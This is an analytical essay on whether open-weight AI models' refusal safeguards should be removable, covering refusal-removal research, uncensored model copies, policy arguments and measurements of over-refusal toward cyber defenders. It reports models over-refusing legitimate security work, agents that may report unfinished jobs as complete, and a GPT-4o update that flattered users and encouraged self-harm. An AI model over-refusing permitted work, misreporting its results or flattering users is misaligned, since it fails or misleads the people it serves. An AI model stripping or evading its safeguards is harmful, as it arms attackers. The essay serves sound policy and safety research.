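# Removable safeguards in open-weight AI models: benefits to legitimate researchers and costs of misuse

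## What removable safeguards are and what developers must decide

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine what a language model writes in response to text. Finding them takes a long and expensive training run, but afterwards they fit in a file. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a widely used release of two models. The larger has about 117 billion parameters, takes up 60.8 gibibytes and runs on a single high-end graphics processor. The smaller runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have.

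The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026), a scientific assessment guided by more than a hundred experts, describes seven levels of access to AI models, and publishing the weights is one point on that scale. At the most closed level, no outsider can use the model. Chat applications and programming interfaces (APIs) are more open, letting users send requests to a model that stays on the company's servers. At the most open level, the developer publishes the training data and code along with the weights. Most models that people call open source are slightly less open than that, because their developers keep the data and training code private.

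Developers usually train open-weight models to refuse requests that the models classify as harmful, but anyone who has the weights can remove this behavior. People disagree about whether that is a benefit or a drawback of open weights, because both security researchers and attackers sometimes want a model that will discuss an attack in detail.

### How a model learns to refuse

A language model first learns from an enormous body of text, which teaches it chemistry and programming among other subjects. For OpenAI's open models, this text contained trillions of words or word fragments. The developer then shapes how the model behaves towards users, mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate the model's answers, and further training makes the kinds of answer they rated highly more likely. OpenAI used a related procedure to teach its open models to refuse a wide range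 of requests, including those for illicit advice, and to withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get round a refusal.

This later training changes what the model will share far more than what it knows. CTC at West Point's *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), an article from a counterterrorism research centre at the US Military Academy, treats having dangerous knowledge and being willing to share it as separate questions, and refusal bears only on willingness. The training is also imprecise. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report, says that some harmful requests get through, while users complain that chatbots refuse innocuous ones, an error researchers call over-refusal.

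A company that runs a model on its own servers does not have to rely on refusal alone. It can screen prompts and outputs, check who its customers are, watch for patterns of abuse and close accounts. It can also reverse a release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases from 2025 on this point. When outside evaluators found that an April update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

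These outer defences are not part of the weights, so people who download the weights don't get them. A developer can publish filters alongside the model, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025) recommends them as protection against accidents and unsophisticated misuse. But the person running the model decides whether to keep them on. That person needs no account, nobody logs the conversation, and no provider can withdraw access.

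A model's training to refuse harmful requests remains in its weights after release. Filtering hazardous material out of the training data also offers protection after release, because a model cannot reveal what it never learned, though a user can still look the material up and give it to the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends this filtering, so it slightly overstates the case when it calls safety training the only mitigation that still applies after release. For anything the model does know, however, the remaining protection is refusal training, which users can remove.

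### Why refusal comes off, and stays off

Trained refusal is easy to remove because it depends on a small part of the model's internal activity. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found this in 13 popular open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, and also found that refusal can be removed with little effect on a model's other abilities. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) refines this finding, reporting that different kinds of refusal are partly distinct inside a model but share a common core.

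Removing safeguards once took time and deep expertise, but software has since automated it, and a person with an inexpensive laptop can now do it. The number of uncensored models, which are published copies with the refusals deliberately taken out, has grown quickly. Removal can degrade the performance of the largest models, and few people own the hardware to run them, but CTC at West Point cites a successful removal on a model with a trillion parameters. Tse and colleagues point out that a company may also weaken the safeguard by accident when it trains a model further on harmless material of its own.

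Most users never need to remove safeguards themselves, because a skilled team can do it once and republish the model for everyone else to download. Hosting sites can take such copies down, which deters casual users, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that no one can recall copies that people have already stored or posted elsewhere. The original weights can't be recalled either, so a developer can't reverse the decision to release them, while one who keeps a model closed can still open it later.

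### Three benefits that the debate runs together

People who defend open models often list their benefits together. When considering whether safeguards should be removable, it helps to distinguish three of these benefits: having the weights, having a model that does not refuse, and letting anyone remove refusal without asking permission.

OpenAI suggested that open models might matter especially in global health, where privacy and cost limit what people can use. A clinic needs the weights to run a model on its own computer, which lets it keep patient records in the building. It also needs them if it wants to adapt the model to a local language or to its own way of taking notes. The clinic can do all this with a model that still refuses harmful requests, so it would lose nothing if refusal were impossible to remove, provided that ordinary adaptation still worked.

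A model that does not refuse is useful for finding out how dangerous a system could become. Before it released gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI trained versions of it for misuse in biology and hacking, to see how far a well-resourced attacker might get. It never published those versions. OpenAI could have run the same test on a model whose weights it kept secret, so this benefit does not require open weights or safeguards that outsiders can remove.

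It is harder to find a clear example of the benefit of removing safeguards without permission. A good candidate is a pilot test by Tech Against Terrorism, the organisation behind the benchmark in CTC at West Point's article. The group paid for the test itself and measured how 27 models respond to requests for help with terrorism. It included two models whose safety training someone had deliberately removed, as a worst case to compare with the standard versions. One complied with 89 percent of the requests and the other with 100 percent. The group didn't need anyone's approval for the comparison, which matters when a test is meant to show how developers' safeguards fail, because a developer who controlled access would be deciding whether to help its own critic. Still, a developer or a government institute might well have lent the group a suitable model if asked, in which case the group gained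 speed and independence from open removal.

The rest of the argument concerns only permissionless removal. The clinic and OpenAI's testers would get what they need even if outsiders could not undo refusal, but Tech Against Terrorism might not. Permissionless removal is also the source of the harm from misuse, because attackers can remove safeguards without giving anyone a reason.

Some cases fall under all three headings, and advocates often cite them, including the 2024 discovery about refusal. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), a statement by Thinking Machines, an AI company that publishes its own models, says that researchers understand how shallow refusal is only because they could study open weights directly. That seems right, but those researchers needed the weights and the freedom to switch refusal off during an experiment, and a developer could in principle have granted both to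 people it had vetted. Thinking Machines itself proposes giving vetted safety researchers white-box access, which covers a model's parameters and internal activity as well as its answers. So the discovery supports permissionless removal only to the extent that a vetting scheme would have rejected those researchers, delayed them or deterred them from applying. Nobody knows how often that would happen, and much of the disagreement comes from differing guesses about it.

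### Defect, fact or benefit

A developer who sees removability as a defect will try to reduce it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international research agenda, describes the misuse of open-weight models as a problem that countries share, partly because the safeguards are relatively easy to remove. It prioritizes methods that would make models reliably "unlearn" dangerous capabilities. An article from CTC at West Point calls for building refusal so deeply into a model that removing it would destroy the capability that made the model worth taking.

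In practice this means doing more before release, either to make refusals harder to remove or to leave less harmful knowledge in the model for anyone who removes them. In August 2025 the UK AI Security Institute judged that attackers could undo existing tamper-resistance methods, which are training techniques meant to make safeguards hard to undo, within minutes. The institute was more hopeful about filtering the training data. Casper and colleagues read the evidence as showing that filtering can keep whole scientific domains out of a model but does little to control a simple tendency such as refusing. They also leave open whether it can work for hacking, where attack and defence draw on much the same knowledge. Defenders should care which approach a developer chooses, because a security team can get round an unwanted refusal in several ways, but if the knowledge itself has been filtered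 out, the team has to put it back.

Another developer might accept that safeguards can be removed and factor this into the decision about whether to release. On this view, the published model's refusal rate is a poor measure of risk. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), which reports OpenAI's tests on gpt-oss, criticised earlier open releases for relying on that rate, since determined attackers will modify the model. Thinking Machines wrote in July 2026 that refusal "cannot be treated as a durable safeguard". It trained versions of its two Inkling models to comply with harmful requests, tested them for weapons and hacking risks, and released the Inkling weights after finding that the altered versions remained comparable to open models already available.

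Because safeguards can be removed, a developer has to test the model with its refusals gone and compare the result with what people can already download. This comparison estimates marginal risk, the harm that the release adds. If the estimate is worrying, the developer can hold the weights back or widen access in stages. Tse and colleagues, whose framework comes from the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, reserve full release for models whose uncensored variants would still pose a broadly acceptable risk. They also say that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one. They describe Z.AI's GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release, in which vetted security partners first tried the model in controlled settings, then Z.AI offered API access, and finally it released the weights.

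This is the most practical of the three positions for a developer releasing a model, but its supporters acknowledge that each release can seem harmless compared with the previous one while the total risk grows. A comparison with existing open models also becomes easier to pass whenever someone publishes a stronger model.

The remaining option is to treat removability as a benefit and preserve it. Developers rarely say this outright. OpenAI called the freedom to modify models "one of the most useful properties of open models", but it was referring to people who tailor a model to their own applications, and it then warned that malicious parties have the same freedom. The maker of one automated removal tool was more direct in an interview for an NPR report carried by WYSU. He objected to a handful of companies deciding what is acceptable, and argued that if only the powerful have unrestricted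 models, existing power structures will become permanent.

A developer who agreed with him would not spend money on tamper resistance or press hosting sites to delete uncensored copies. It might publish a helpful-only version itself, trained to comply with every request, so that researchers had a documented model to work with instead of one modified by an anonymous stranger. It could still run worst-case tests and decide that a particular model was too dangerous to publish.

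For now, a developer can preserve removability by doing nothing. According to CTC at West Point, no open-weight laboratory has convincingly shown in public that it can build refusals that resist removal, so anyone who publishes weights today lets users strip the safeguards, whether they want to or not. Worst-case testing is compatible with either reducing removability or preserving it, and Thinking Machines already combines it with research on keeping dangerous knowledge out of its models. Reducing and preserving removability do conflict, and the conflict will grow if tamper resistance improves, because safeguards that attackers couldn't remove would also stop outside testers who had not asked permission.

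## The arguments for and against counting removability as a benefit

Much of the public debate over open models is broader than removability. In July 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published an open letter in favour of open weights after reports that the Trump administration might ban Chinese open models from domestic use. Wright (2026), in *AI's 'Abliteration' Problem Is Bigger Than China*, reports that Meta, Microsoft and the model-hosting site Hugging Face endorsed the letter, while Anthropic and OpenAI did not. ("Abliteration" is a nickname for one common way of removing refusals.) The split matches commercial interests, since Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, while Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed ones.

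Huang wrote that startups, universities and public institutions could build on advanced models without training their own. They could do this almost as well with a model whose refusals were permanent. He also claimed that open models are easier to safeguard because a broad community of researchers can examine them. This supports removability more directly, since examining a safeguard properly can require switching it off. But the main arguments for removability are about attackers, independent research and personal freedom.

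### Do refusals stop only the law-abiding?

The security argument for counting removability as a benefit is that refusals put defenders at a disadvantage, which the freedom to remove them reduces. Attackers can strip a model's refusals or download a copy from someone who has, while defenders who use the model as its provider supplies it are still refused.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, cites earlier research showing that criminals increasingly build malicious services on such models. Security Boulevard's *What is an Uncensored Model and Why Do I Need It* argues, as many in the security industry do, that defenders need these models because adversaries already have them. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, made a similar point about national policy. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes him as seeing "no reason to limit American models on tasks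 that Chinese models handle".

Advocates often cite a break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), commercial models refused to analyse the attack logs, so the company ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) quotes the company's complaint that "the attacker was bound by no usage policy". But Hugging Face used the Chinese developer's own release of GLM-5.2, not an uncensored copy, so the episode is evidence for open weights and looser refusals more than for removability. Removability did not help the attacker either. *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, a letter in a newsletter that treats the incident as a vindication of open models, says the attack apparently came from an autonomous agent that OpenAI was testing.

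The argument is also weaker for open models than for hosted ones. A defender who holds the weights can remove refusals as easily as a criminal can, so at present an open model's refusals stop only people who don't bother to remove them. The unfairness would become real if tamper resistance improved enough to stop small security teams but not state-backed hackers. Developers therefore have reason to be careful about partly effective tamper resistance, but this doesn't show that removing refusals helps defenders much today.

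Critics mostly dispute the inference that refusals don't stop attackers because attackers can remove them, since attackers differ in skill and patience. Stokel-Walker (2026), writing for the AI news site Transformer, grants that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but distinguishes this from offering everyone copies of models with the safeguards already removed. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told him that a collection of such copies is "a natural magnet for the bad guys" and that somebody may need to talk to Hugging Face about it.

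Download figures give this reply some weight. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), a Financial Times report, cites Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, the maker of removal software whom NPR interviewed. He said that people had used his tool to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times, or roughly 3,700 times each. These figures don't count individual people, let alone criminals, but clearly most people who get an uncensored model didn't remove the safeguards themselves.

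The same report also weakens this point. The newspaper's staff stripped the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. At that speed, deleting the finished copies would put off only people who are unwilling to spend ten minutes or don't know that removal is possible. Some would-be offenders do lack that knowledge. WYSU describes a cybercrime forum where a user who wanted AI to make scam calls asked how to get round a model's guardrails and learned of a removal tool from a single reply.

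### Should researchers need a company's permission?

A second argument is that legitimate users need models without safeguards for some of their work. Security Boulevard lists testing an organisation's own systems for weaknesses, judging what an adversary with such a model could do, and preparing for attacks that future models might carry out. Samuel Hunter, who directs research at a US counterterrorism research consortium, told NPR that police might use a modified model to simulate terrorist attacks.

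Security Boulevard's article also explains why refusal works poorly for these users. Its writer imagines asking a model how to get past a building's security. The model should refuse to help a burglar, but a person hired to test the building's security would ask the same question in the same words. Whether the request is legitimate depends on who is asking and why, which the model can't judge from the wording alone.

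Opponents of removability agree that a model can't tell a legitimate tester from a malicious user, but they argue that a download page can't either, so nobody can confine removal to people with good reasons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly notes that it can be difficult to distinguish legitimate uses from malicious ones once weights are public. A company that keeps its model closed has more evidence to judge by because, as Adam Hadley notes in his article for CTC at West Point, it can see who is using the model and for what.

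Supporters of removability reply that vetted access is the arrangement they object to, since Tech Against Terrorism would have needed permission from the companies it was testing. Small defenders also fear that vetting will shut them out. The reply is fair, but it defends only part of the original argument, which claims both that some research requires a model that complies and that no company should decide who gets one. Vetted access could fully meet the research need without resolving the objection to companies deciding.

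How much researchers need removable safeguards depends on their work. Someone who wants thousands of abusive messages to train a filter can probably use any model that will write them, including an old one. Someone studying how a particular new model's refusals fail needs that model and the freedom to modify it. People who argue for removability tend to treat the first researcher's need as if it were as urgent as the second's.

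A person can also value open weights for research and still see removability as a defect. Rambhatla, whose University of Waterloo team built a standard way of testing open models against tampering, takes roughly this view. The university's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* quotes the researcher as calling open-weight models "essential to AI research and accountability", alongside a warning that the consequences of stripping safeguards will grow as models become more powerful.

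### Should adults control their own tools?

Weidmann bases his case on users' freedom rather than on benefits to researchers. He calls safety training "censorship", and told Stokel-Walker that removing it simply "turns a model into an answering machine". In his interview with NPR, he compared AI models to search engines and said criminals use them because criminals use tools. On this view, what adults ask a program on their own computer is their own business, and if they go on to hurt someone, the law can deal with them as it does with anyone who misuses a tool.

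This argument is about liberty, so it doesn't depend on whether researchers outnumber attackers. But the freedom to alter something you have doesn't oblige anyone else to supply it. Even if Weidmann is right that nobody should stop him editing weights on his own machine, a developer could still keep its next model closed, or publish one that is hard to edit, without taking anything away from him.

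The risk of harm to others also limits the argument for letting users remove safeguards. A person who uses an uncensored model to write crude fiction for private reading mostly affects themselves. But the Financial Times found that an altered version of Google's Gemma 3 would also answer a question about spreading poison gas through a crowded room. Punishing the user afterwards is a weak safeguard against such an attack, because the people in the room would already have been harmed.

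Hunter's observations count against the comparison with search engines. He described altered models responding with bubbly enthusiasm to a plan to build a bomb, encouragement that a list of search results doesn't give, and worried about how this might affect a user with no other company. Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, had already argued that AI systems are awkward to govern because they can "contain" content and also serve as open-ended tools. Rules written for publications or for equipment therefore only partly fit them.

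Hugging Face's policy forbids models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. But as Stokel-Walker notes, removing a model's safeguards doesn't show that anyone designed it for those purposes. In July 2026 the site hosted more than 6,500 models whose tags indicated that their safeguards had been removed. In early October it took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its maker openly marketed for offensive hacking, but it left up others with similar marketing and did not answer questions about the difference. A rule based on intended purpose lets an uploader avoid removal by describing the same model neutrally.

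George Kurtz, the head of the security company CrowdStrike, focuses instead on capability. At a conference in November 2026 he said that open models are getting almost as good as the best closed ones, so that "frontier capability is available to anyone, regardless of intent". He later told Stokel-Walker that models with their refusals removed were "certainly problematic". Kurtz sells protection against such attacks and has a reason to stress the danger, but he identifies a weakness in the argument from tools. A model that knows little is harmless, but the argument as Weidmann puts it would apply equally to a model that could design a pandemic virus, and few people who accept it for today's models would accept it for that one.

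### A mistake that nobody can take back

The remaining objection is that a developer who wrongly publishes a model cannot recall its weights. For this reason Hadley, writing for CTC at West Point, calls releasing weights "potentially catastrophically irreversible". A developer who wrongly withholds a model can still release it later, so when the two errors are about equally likely, there is a case for leaning towards withholding.

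Defenders of removability can answer that withholding a model also does permanent harm. Nobody can undo a hospital break-in that an unrestricted model would have helped prevent. They can add that holding back one model gains little time. According to the Financial Times, open systems have historically taken six to twelve months to narrow the gap with leading closed ones, and if Kurtz is right, the gap is now small.

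These replies weaken the objection for a model that is level with its open competitors. They do little against it for a model that is well ahead, because attackers could do a great deal of damage with six months of exclusive use. Noam Schwartz, whose company Alice ran tests with the Financial Times, said that "the genie is out of the bottle", which is true of copies already in circulation but doesn't apply to a model that its developer has yet to publish. Weidmann is working to keep his tool available in case hosting sites start to remove uncensored models, so developers shouldn't count on takedowns to correct a mistaken release.

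Some of the people closest to the subject are undecided. Andrew Arditi, whose 2024 discovery about refusal underlies much of today's removal software, told Stokel-Walker, "I honestly feel a bit torn," when asked about uncensored models.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Most of these disagreements come down to what people would do if they couldn't remove a new model's refusals. Some would find another way to do the same thing, and removability makes little difference to them, whether they are researchers or criminals. Its value therefore depends on the people who have no substitute:

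Net value = (legitimate users with no substitute × benefit to each) − (misusers with no substitute × harm from each)

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 1,000 researchers want a new model without refusals and vetted access serves 80 percent of them, leaving 200 who benefit from permissionless removal. Suppose also that 250 people want the model for harmful purposes, but older uncensored models already do what 90 percent of them want, leaving 25 who need the new one. Removability is then a net benefit if the harm from one misuse is less than eight times the benefit to one researcher.

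Suppose the new model is far more capable than any available model, so that older models satisfy only 20 percent of the misusers. That leaves 200 misusers against 200 researchers, and the balance point falls to one from eight, even though people's motives and the number of people on each side are unchanged.

The table gives the balance point for different assumptions. A high number favours removability, because misuse would have to be very harmful to outweigh the benefit.

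| Researchers served by vetted access | Older models serve 90% of misusers | Older models serve 20% of misusers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 5 |
| 80% | 8 | 1 |
| 95% | 2 | 0.25 |

The better vetting programmes work, the weaker the case for removability. Two people who agree about every danger can therefore reach opposite conclusions if they disagree about how well vetting works.

The example also shows a problem with the claim that attackers already have what they need. If older uncensored models are good enough for 90 percent of misusers, they may be good enough for many researchers too. Suppose they serve 90 percent of the 200 researchers whom vetting failed. That leaves 20 researchers who still need the new model, against 25 misusers, and the balance point drops from 8 to 0.8. An advocate who says that a new release adds nothing for attackers because the old models suffice needs to explain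 why they don't suffice for defenders. Sometimes there is a good explanation. For example, a security team may need to find every flaw in a system, while an attacker needs only one, so a better model could be worth more to the team.

The first of two simplifications that favour removability is that the sum treats all misuse as equally harmful, when a single attack can outweigh everything else. If 24 of the 25 misusers each cause harm equal to one researcher's gain, and the last causes a thousand times as much, the total harm is 1,024 against a total benefit of 200. The average harm per misuser wouldn't show that one person caused most of it, and a developer could easily leave that rare case out of the calculation.

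The calculation also assumes that older uncensored models are already available, which is correct for a developer deciding about one release. But those models exist because earlier developers published weights with removable refusals. Without those models, all 250 misusers would lack a substitute, and the balance point would again be 0.8.

### The precedent of penetration-testing tools

Security professionals had a version of this argument long before anyone could download a capable language model. A penetration test is an authorised attack on a computer system to find its weaknesses before criminals do. Testers have published many of their tools, which anyone can use. GitHub, a code-sharing site, used the same reasoning when the Financial Times asked about software that removes models' safeguards. It said it bans material directly supporting unlawful attacks but allows code that people could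 use to develop malware, because this has "educational value and provides a net benefit to the security community".

Litvak (2020), in *VB2020*, describes a debate over free security tools whose arguments apply almost unchanged to removable safeguards. Critics say that the tools arm adversaries and save them from having to develop their own. Supporters say that the tools educate defenders, keep testers up to date and bring new people into a profession that needs them. Litvak, then a researcher at the security company Intezer, found very little evidence for either view and set out to learn who had used the tools.

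To find borrowed code, he compiled popular tools with many different settings to generate the patterns each could leave in a finished program, then searched millions of malware samples for those patterns (Virus Bulletin, *The OST map*). The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* (2020) reports that he checked 80 projects this way and added 29 script-based tools from security companies' published reports.

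The users ranged from ransomware gangs to government agencies. Litvak sorted them into three levels of skill. The least skilled groups copied code with little understanding and often forgot to remove incriminating traces. Attackers at the middle level, mostly ordinary cybercriminals, could adapt what they took. The most skilled groups, many of them state-sponsored, worked the tools into their own systems. So the tools reached both beginners who might have struggled without them and experts who could surely have managed.

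It is harder to say whether this added to the number of attacks. Litvak thought that criminal groups used public tools largely to save money, because they have fewer resources than governments. SecurityWeek's *Attackers Increasingly Abuse Open Source Security Tools* reports that Kaspersky Lab similarly found groups adopting free tools instead of writing or buying their own. A free tool saves money for attackers who would otherwise have bought one, but gives a new ability to those who could neither build nor buy one. The worked example had to invent a figure for how many attackers fall into each group. TechRadar's *Security community tools help intruders* argues that public tools do help attackers, but concedes that nobody can be sure whether top groups put their own tools aside or never had any.

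Gridinsoft's *Hackers are increasingly using open source tools for attacks*, a security company's account of the study, reports that public tools for stealing passwords were unpopular with criminals. The researchers attributed this to the black market, which already offered similar products that did more. Publishing a tool seems to have mattered least where attackers already had something better, as the substitutes argument predicts.

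The same account supports Woodward's worry about convenience. Criminals rarely used tools that demanded deep understanding, even when the advantages were obvious, and Intezer suggested that people who publish such tools should complicate their code on purpose. TechRadar's *Cybercriminals are turning security tools into a means of attack* offers similar evidence. Researchers found two testing products, Cobalt Strike and Metasploit, on a quarter of the servers they identified as controlling malicious software. They attributed the popularity of such tools partly to their graphical interfaces and thorough documentation.

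An uncensored chat model is easier to use than either product because it takes requests in plain language and can explain its answers. Unskilled criminals stayed away from the more demanding tools because they were hard to use. Difficulty would deter fewer of them from using a model, so the precedent probably understates the risk in this respect.

The comparison with public hacking tools may also overstate how much defenders gain. Because many attackers borrowed the same code, Litvak could write rules to detect it, and Intezer used his map to find samples of malware from the Lazarus hacking group that had gone almost undetected. A model can write different code for each user, which would leave less for such rules to match. Public tools also made attackers harder to identify. The Turla group used Metasploit for its first step into a network so that a failed attempt would leave only generic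 traces, and shared models could help hide attackers in the same way.

This evidence does not settle the case against publishing, because the study counted attackers who used the tools but not the break-ins that testers prevented with them. Litvak told The Daily Swig that "hard data for the benefits" was missing, though he doubted that the tools attackers liked most, those for controlling a victim's computer remotely, helped defenders much. Security professionals still use public tools. Hilt and Zahravi, of the security company Trend Micro, call red-team tools, which testers use to imitate attackers, essential for security testing, and propose ethical guidelines and better detection to address misuse. A supporter of removability can fairly cite this as an example of experts accepting a risk for the sake of a benefit. However, those experts could read the code to see what the tools were able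 to do, while a developer can only estimate what a new model will do once its refusals are gone.

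## How often refusals block legitimate defenders

Removing a model's refusals helps a security team only if those refusals would have stopped its work. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, March 2026) provides the most direct measurement of how often that happens. The researchers work at Scale AI, which prepares training data and tests for AI developers.

### Students under attack

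In the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, teams of American students keep live computer systems running while professional testers try to break in. Campbell and colleagues analysed 2,390 exchanges from the competition, each a single request and its reply. The replies came from three models released in 2024: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3. The competition permits everything the students were doing, so the researchers treated every refusal as an error.

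A program searched the replies for phrases typical of refusals, such as statements that the model could not help, mentions of policy and warnings about misuse. The researchers counted flat refusals, deflections and answers without usable detail as the same outcome.

| Exchanges | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All 2,390 | 12.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| Llama 3.3 | 6.6% |
| Request with offensive vocabulary | 30.5% |
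| Request without it | 11.2% |
| Request with a claim of authorisation | 21.8% |
| Request without one | 11.6% |
| System hardening | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

Offensive vocabulary here means any of eleven words, including "exploit", "payload" and "shell". System hardening means tightening a system's settings to make it harder to break into, yet requests for help with it were refused nearly half the time.

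Students who named the competition or said they were on the blue team (the defenders) were refused more often than students who didn't. Campbell and colleagues suggest that a justification may mark a request as sensitive, or that models have learned to treat such claims as signs of a jailbreak because people attempting jailbreaks often make them. To test whether the claim itself caused refusals, they had a language model rewrite requests without it. The refusal rate on those tasks fell from 21.8 to 13.7 percent.

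This test has two weaknesses. The researchers say they rewrote requests that the models had refused, but they don't report resending any unchanged. Models' answers vary between attempts, so some of the original requests would probably have succeeded if resent. Their example also asks for a program that would try default passwords on every web application on a network. The student wanted it for training, but a cautious reader might not call it defensive.

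Alarming words in the requests explain only a small part of the refusals. Based on the percentages, about 120 of the 2,390 requests contained any of the eleven words, and the models refused about 36 of those. The other 255 or so refusals were for requests that contained none of the words.

Campbell and colleagues reached a similar result when they tried to predict which requests models would refuse. They scored each method on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A method that used only whether a request contained an offensive word or a claim of authorisation scored 0.572, while one that used a numerical representation of the whole request scored 0.827. Models seem to react to a request's overall resemblance to harmful ones, so defenders can't prevent refusals just by avoiding certain words.

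### How far to trust the figures

The detector crudely counts any reply containing the phrase "potentially malicious" as a refusal, although that may be what someone asking about a suspicious file needs to hear. This probably inflates the figure for malware analysis in particular. When three of the researchers read 200 replies, they judged 35 percent to be refusals, while the detector flagged 50 percent.

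They conclude that their published rates are upper bounds, but this doesn't quite follow. They describe the 200 replies as a random sample, but a detector that flags 12.2 percent of all replies should flag about 24 in a random 200, not 100. The sample probably contained extra refusals. The agreement figures imply that the detector wrongly flagged about 35 of the 200 replies and missed about five real refusals. If flagged and unflagged replies in the full set have the same error rates as those in the sample, the false alarms and misses roughly cancel out and the true overall rate is close to 12 percent, though the figures for particular topics could still be wrong.

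The highest refusal rates may also be based on very few requests. Campbell and colleagues don't give the size of each task category, so the 43.8 percent refusal rate for system hardening could mean 7 refusals out of 16 or 70 out of 160. The category could easily be small, because their rules include a request only if it contains terms such as "harden" or "lock down". They report that models refused half of the requests that combined an offensive word with a claim of authorisation, the highest rate in the data, but the other percentages imply that there were only about ten such requests.

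It is also unclear whether the refusals did any damage. A student could reword the question, try another model or look up the answer. The competition scores its teams, and the researchers describe comparing each team's refusal rate with its score, but they report no result.

The competition data also lack requests that a model should refuse, so a low refusal rate could reflect good judgement or none, and a model that answered everything would rank best. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in biology. It uses 141 prompts in matched sets of three that keep the framing constant while varying the danger, and adds 15 prompts that every model should refuse.

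### What removal would have added

Llama 3.3 was the only one of the three models whose safeguards a student could have removed, and it refused least, at about 6.6 percent of requests. Removing its safeguards could have helped with at most that share. A student using Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have avoided more refusals by switching to the unmodified Llama, and could have expected about two-thirds fewer. The researchers did not measure the quality of the answers, so Llama's may have been worse.

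Even rare refusals matter more when a model works by itself. Campbell and colleagues point out that a person can rephrase a question, but an autonomous agent may fail silently and report the job as complete. If an agent needed ten answers in a row and the model had a 6.6 percent chance of refusing each one, the agent would get all ten only about half the time.

Refusals in the competition data clustered, rather than occurring at random as that calculation assumes. When a model refused a request, 32.7 percent of the ten most similar requests were also refused, compared with 12.3 percent when a model answered. Most jobs would therefore meet fewer refusals than the calculation suggests, while a few would meet them repeatedly. A team whose work falls into one of those clusters would benefit from removing the safeguards, even if the average defender would hardly notice the difference.

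### Do newer models refuse less?

In *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) tested eight newer models for the AI security company Gray Swan. Each model acted as an agent and tried to find and exploit flaws in websites. In one set of 20 tasks, the targets were bare practice pages that were built only to demonstrate a flaw and appeared under the web addresses of real organisations.

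Nemotron Super 120B, the only model that the researchers included as an open-weight model, refused 3 percent of these tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 13 percent, Claude Opus 4.5 refused 85 percent, and GPT-5.2 and two others refused all of them. Every task involved an attack, so these rates don't show how often the models refuse ordinary defensive work. The addresses also belonged to organisations in government, healthcare, electricity and transport, so a model could reasonably, though mistakenly, refuse to attack what looked like a hospital.

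Nemotron, the open-weight model, again refused least, but it could rarely do the work. Jones and colleagues multiplied each model's success rate by how often it attempted the work, which gave Nemotron a score of 2 percent against 74 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Removing Nemotron's few refusals would therefore have done almost nothing for a defender. The researchers attribute its failures to weak general skills as an agent, which led to errors such as badly formed commands to its tools.

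The models also refused often on practice pages but rarely on real websites. The researchers next put the flawed pages inside real websites from the same four sectors, which they think models should always refuse to attack. Six of the eight models refused 5 percent of the time or less, and Opus 4.5 never refused, though it had been very cautious about the practice pages. A model investigated the target and then declined in only 18 of 800 runs. Removing refusals would stop models from wrongly blocking defenders, but these models also needed to refuse more often when the target was real.

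The loudest complaints of 2026 concern hosted models, whose providers add separate filters, called classifiers, that can block a request even when the model itself would have answered it. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the safeguards on its generally available models "block most cyber work". Anthropic deliberately blocks some harmless requests by setting a safety margin that lets through only requests that look plainly safe. It made this margin wider for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models.

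An informal test suggests that these filters mainly block practical work. In June 2026, a tester called seconds0 put 15 textbook questions about computer security to Fable 5, and the security filter blocked none of them. In the same test, the model's safeguards blocked every high-school biology question.

Anthropic has since relaxed the security filters. Fable 5.1 let all users search source code for vulnerabilities but still blocked some benign requests. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, produced about 60 percent fewer security blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing. When Fable 5.2 does block a security request, an older model answers instead. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. If so, more than half of the earlier blocks added no protection,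 which suggests that developers can greatly reduce over-refusal without making models less safe. But the 60 percent figure doesn't show what share of legitimate requests the filters still block.

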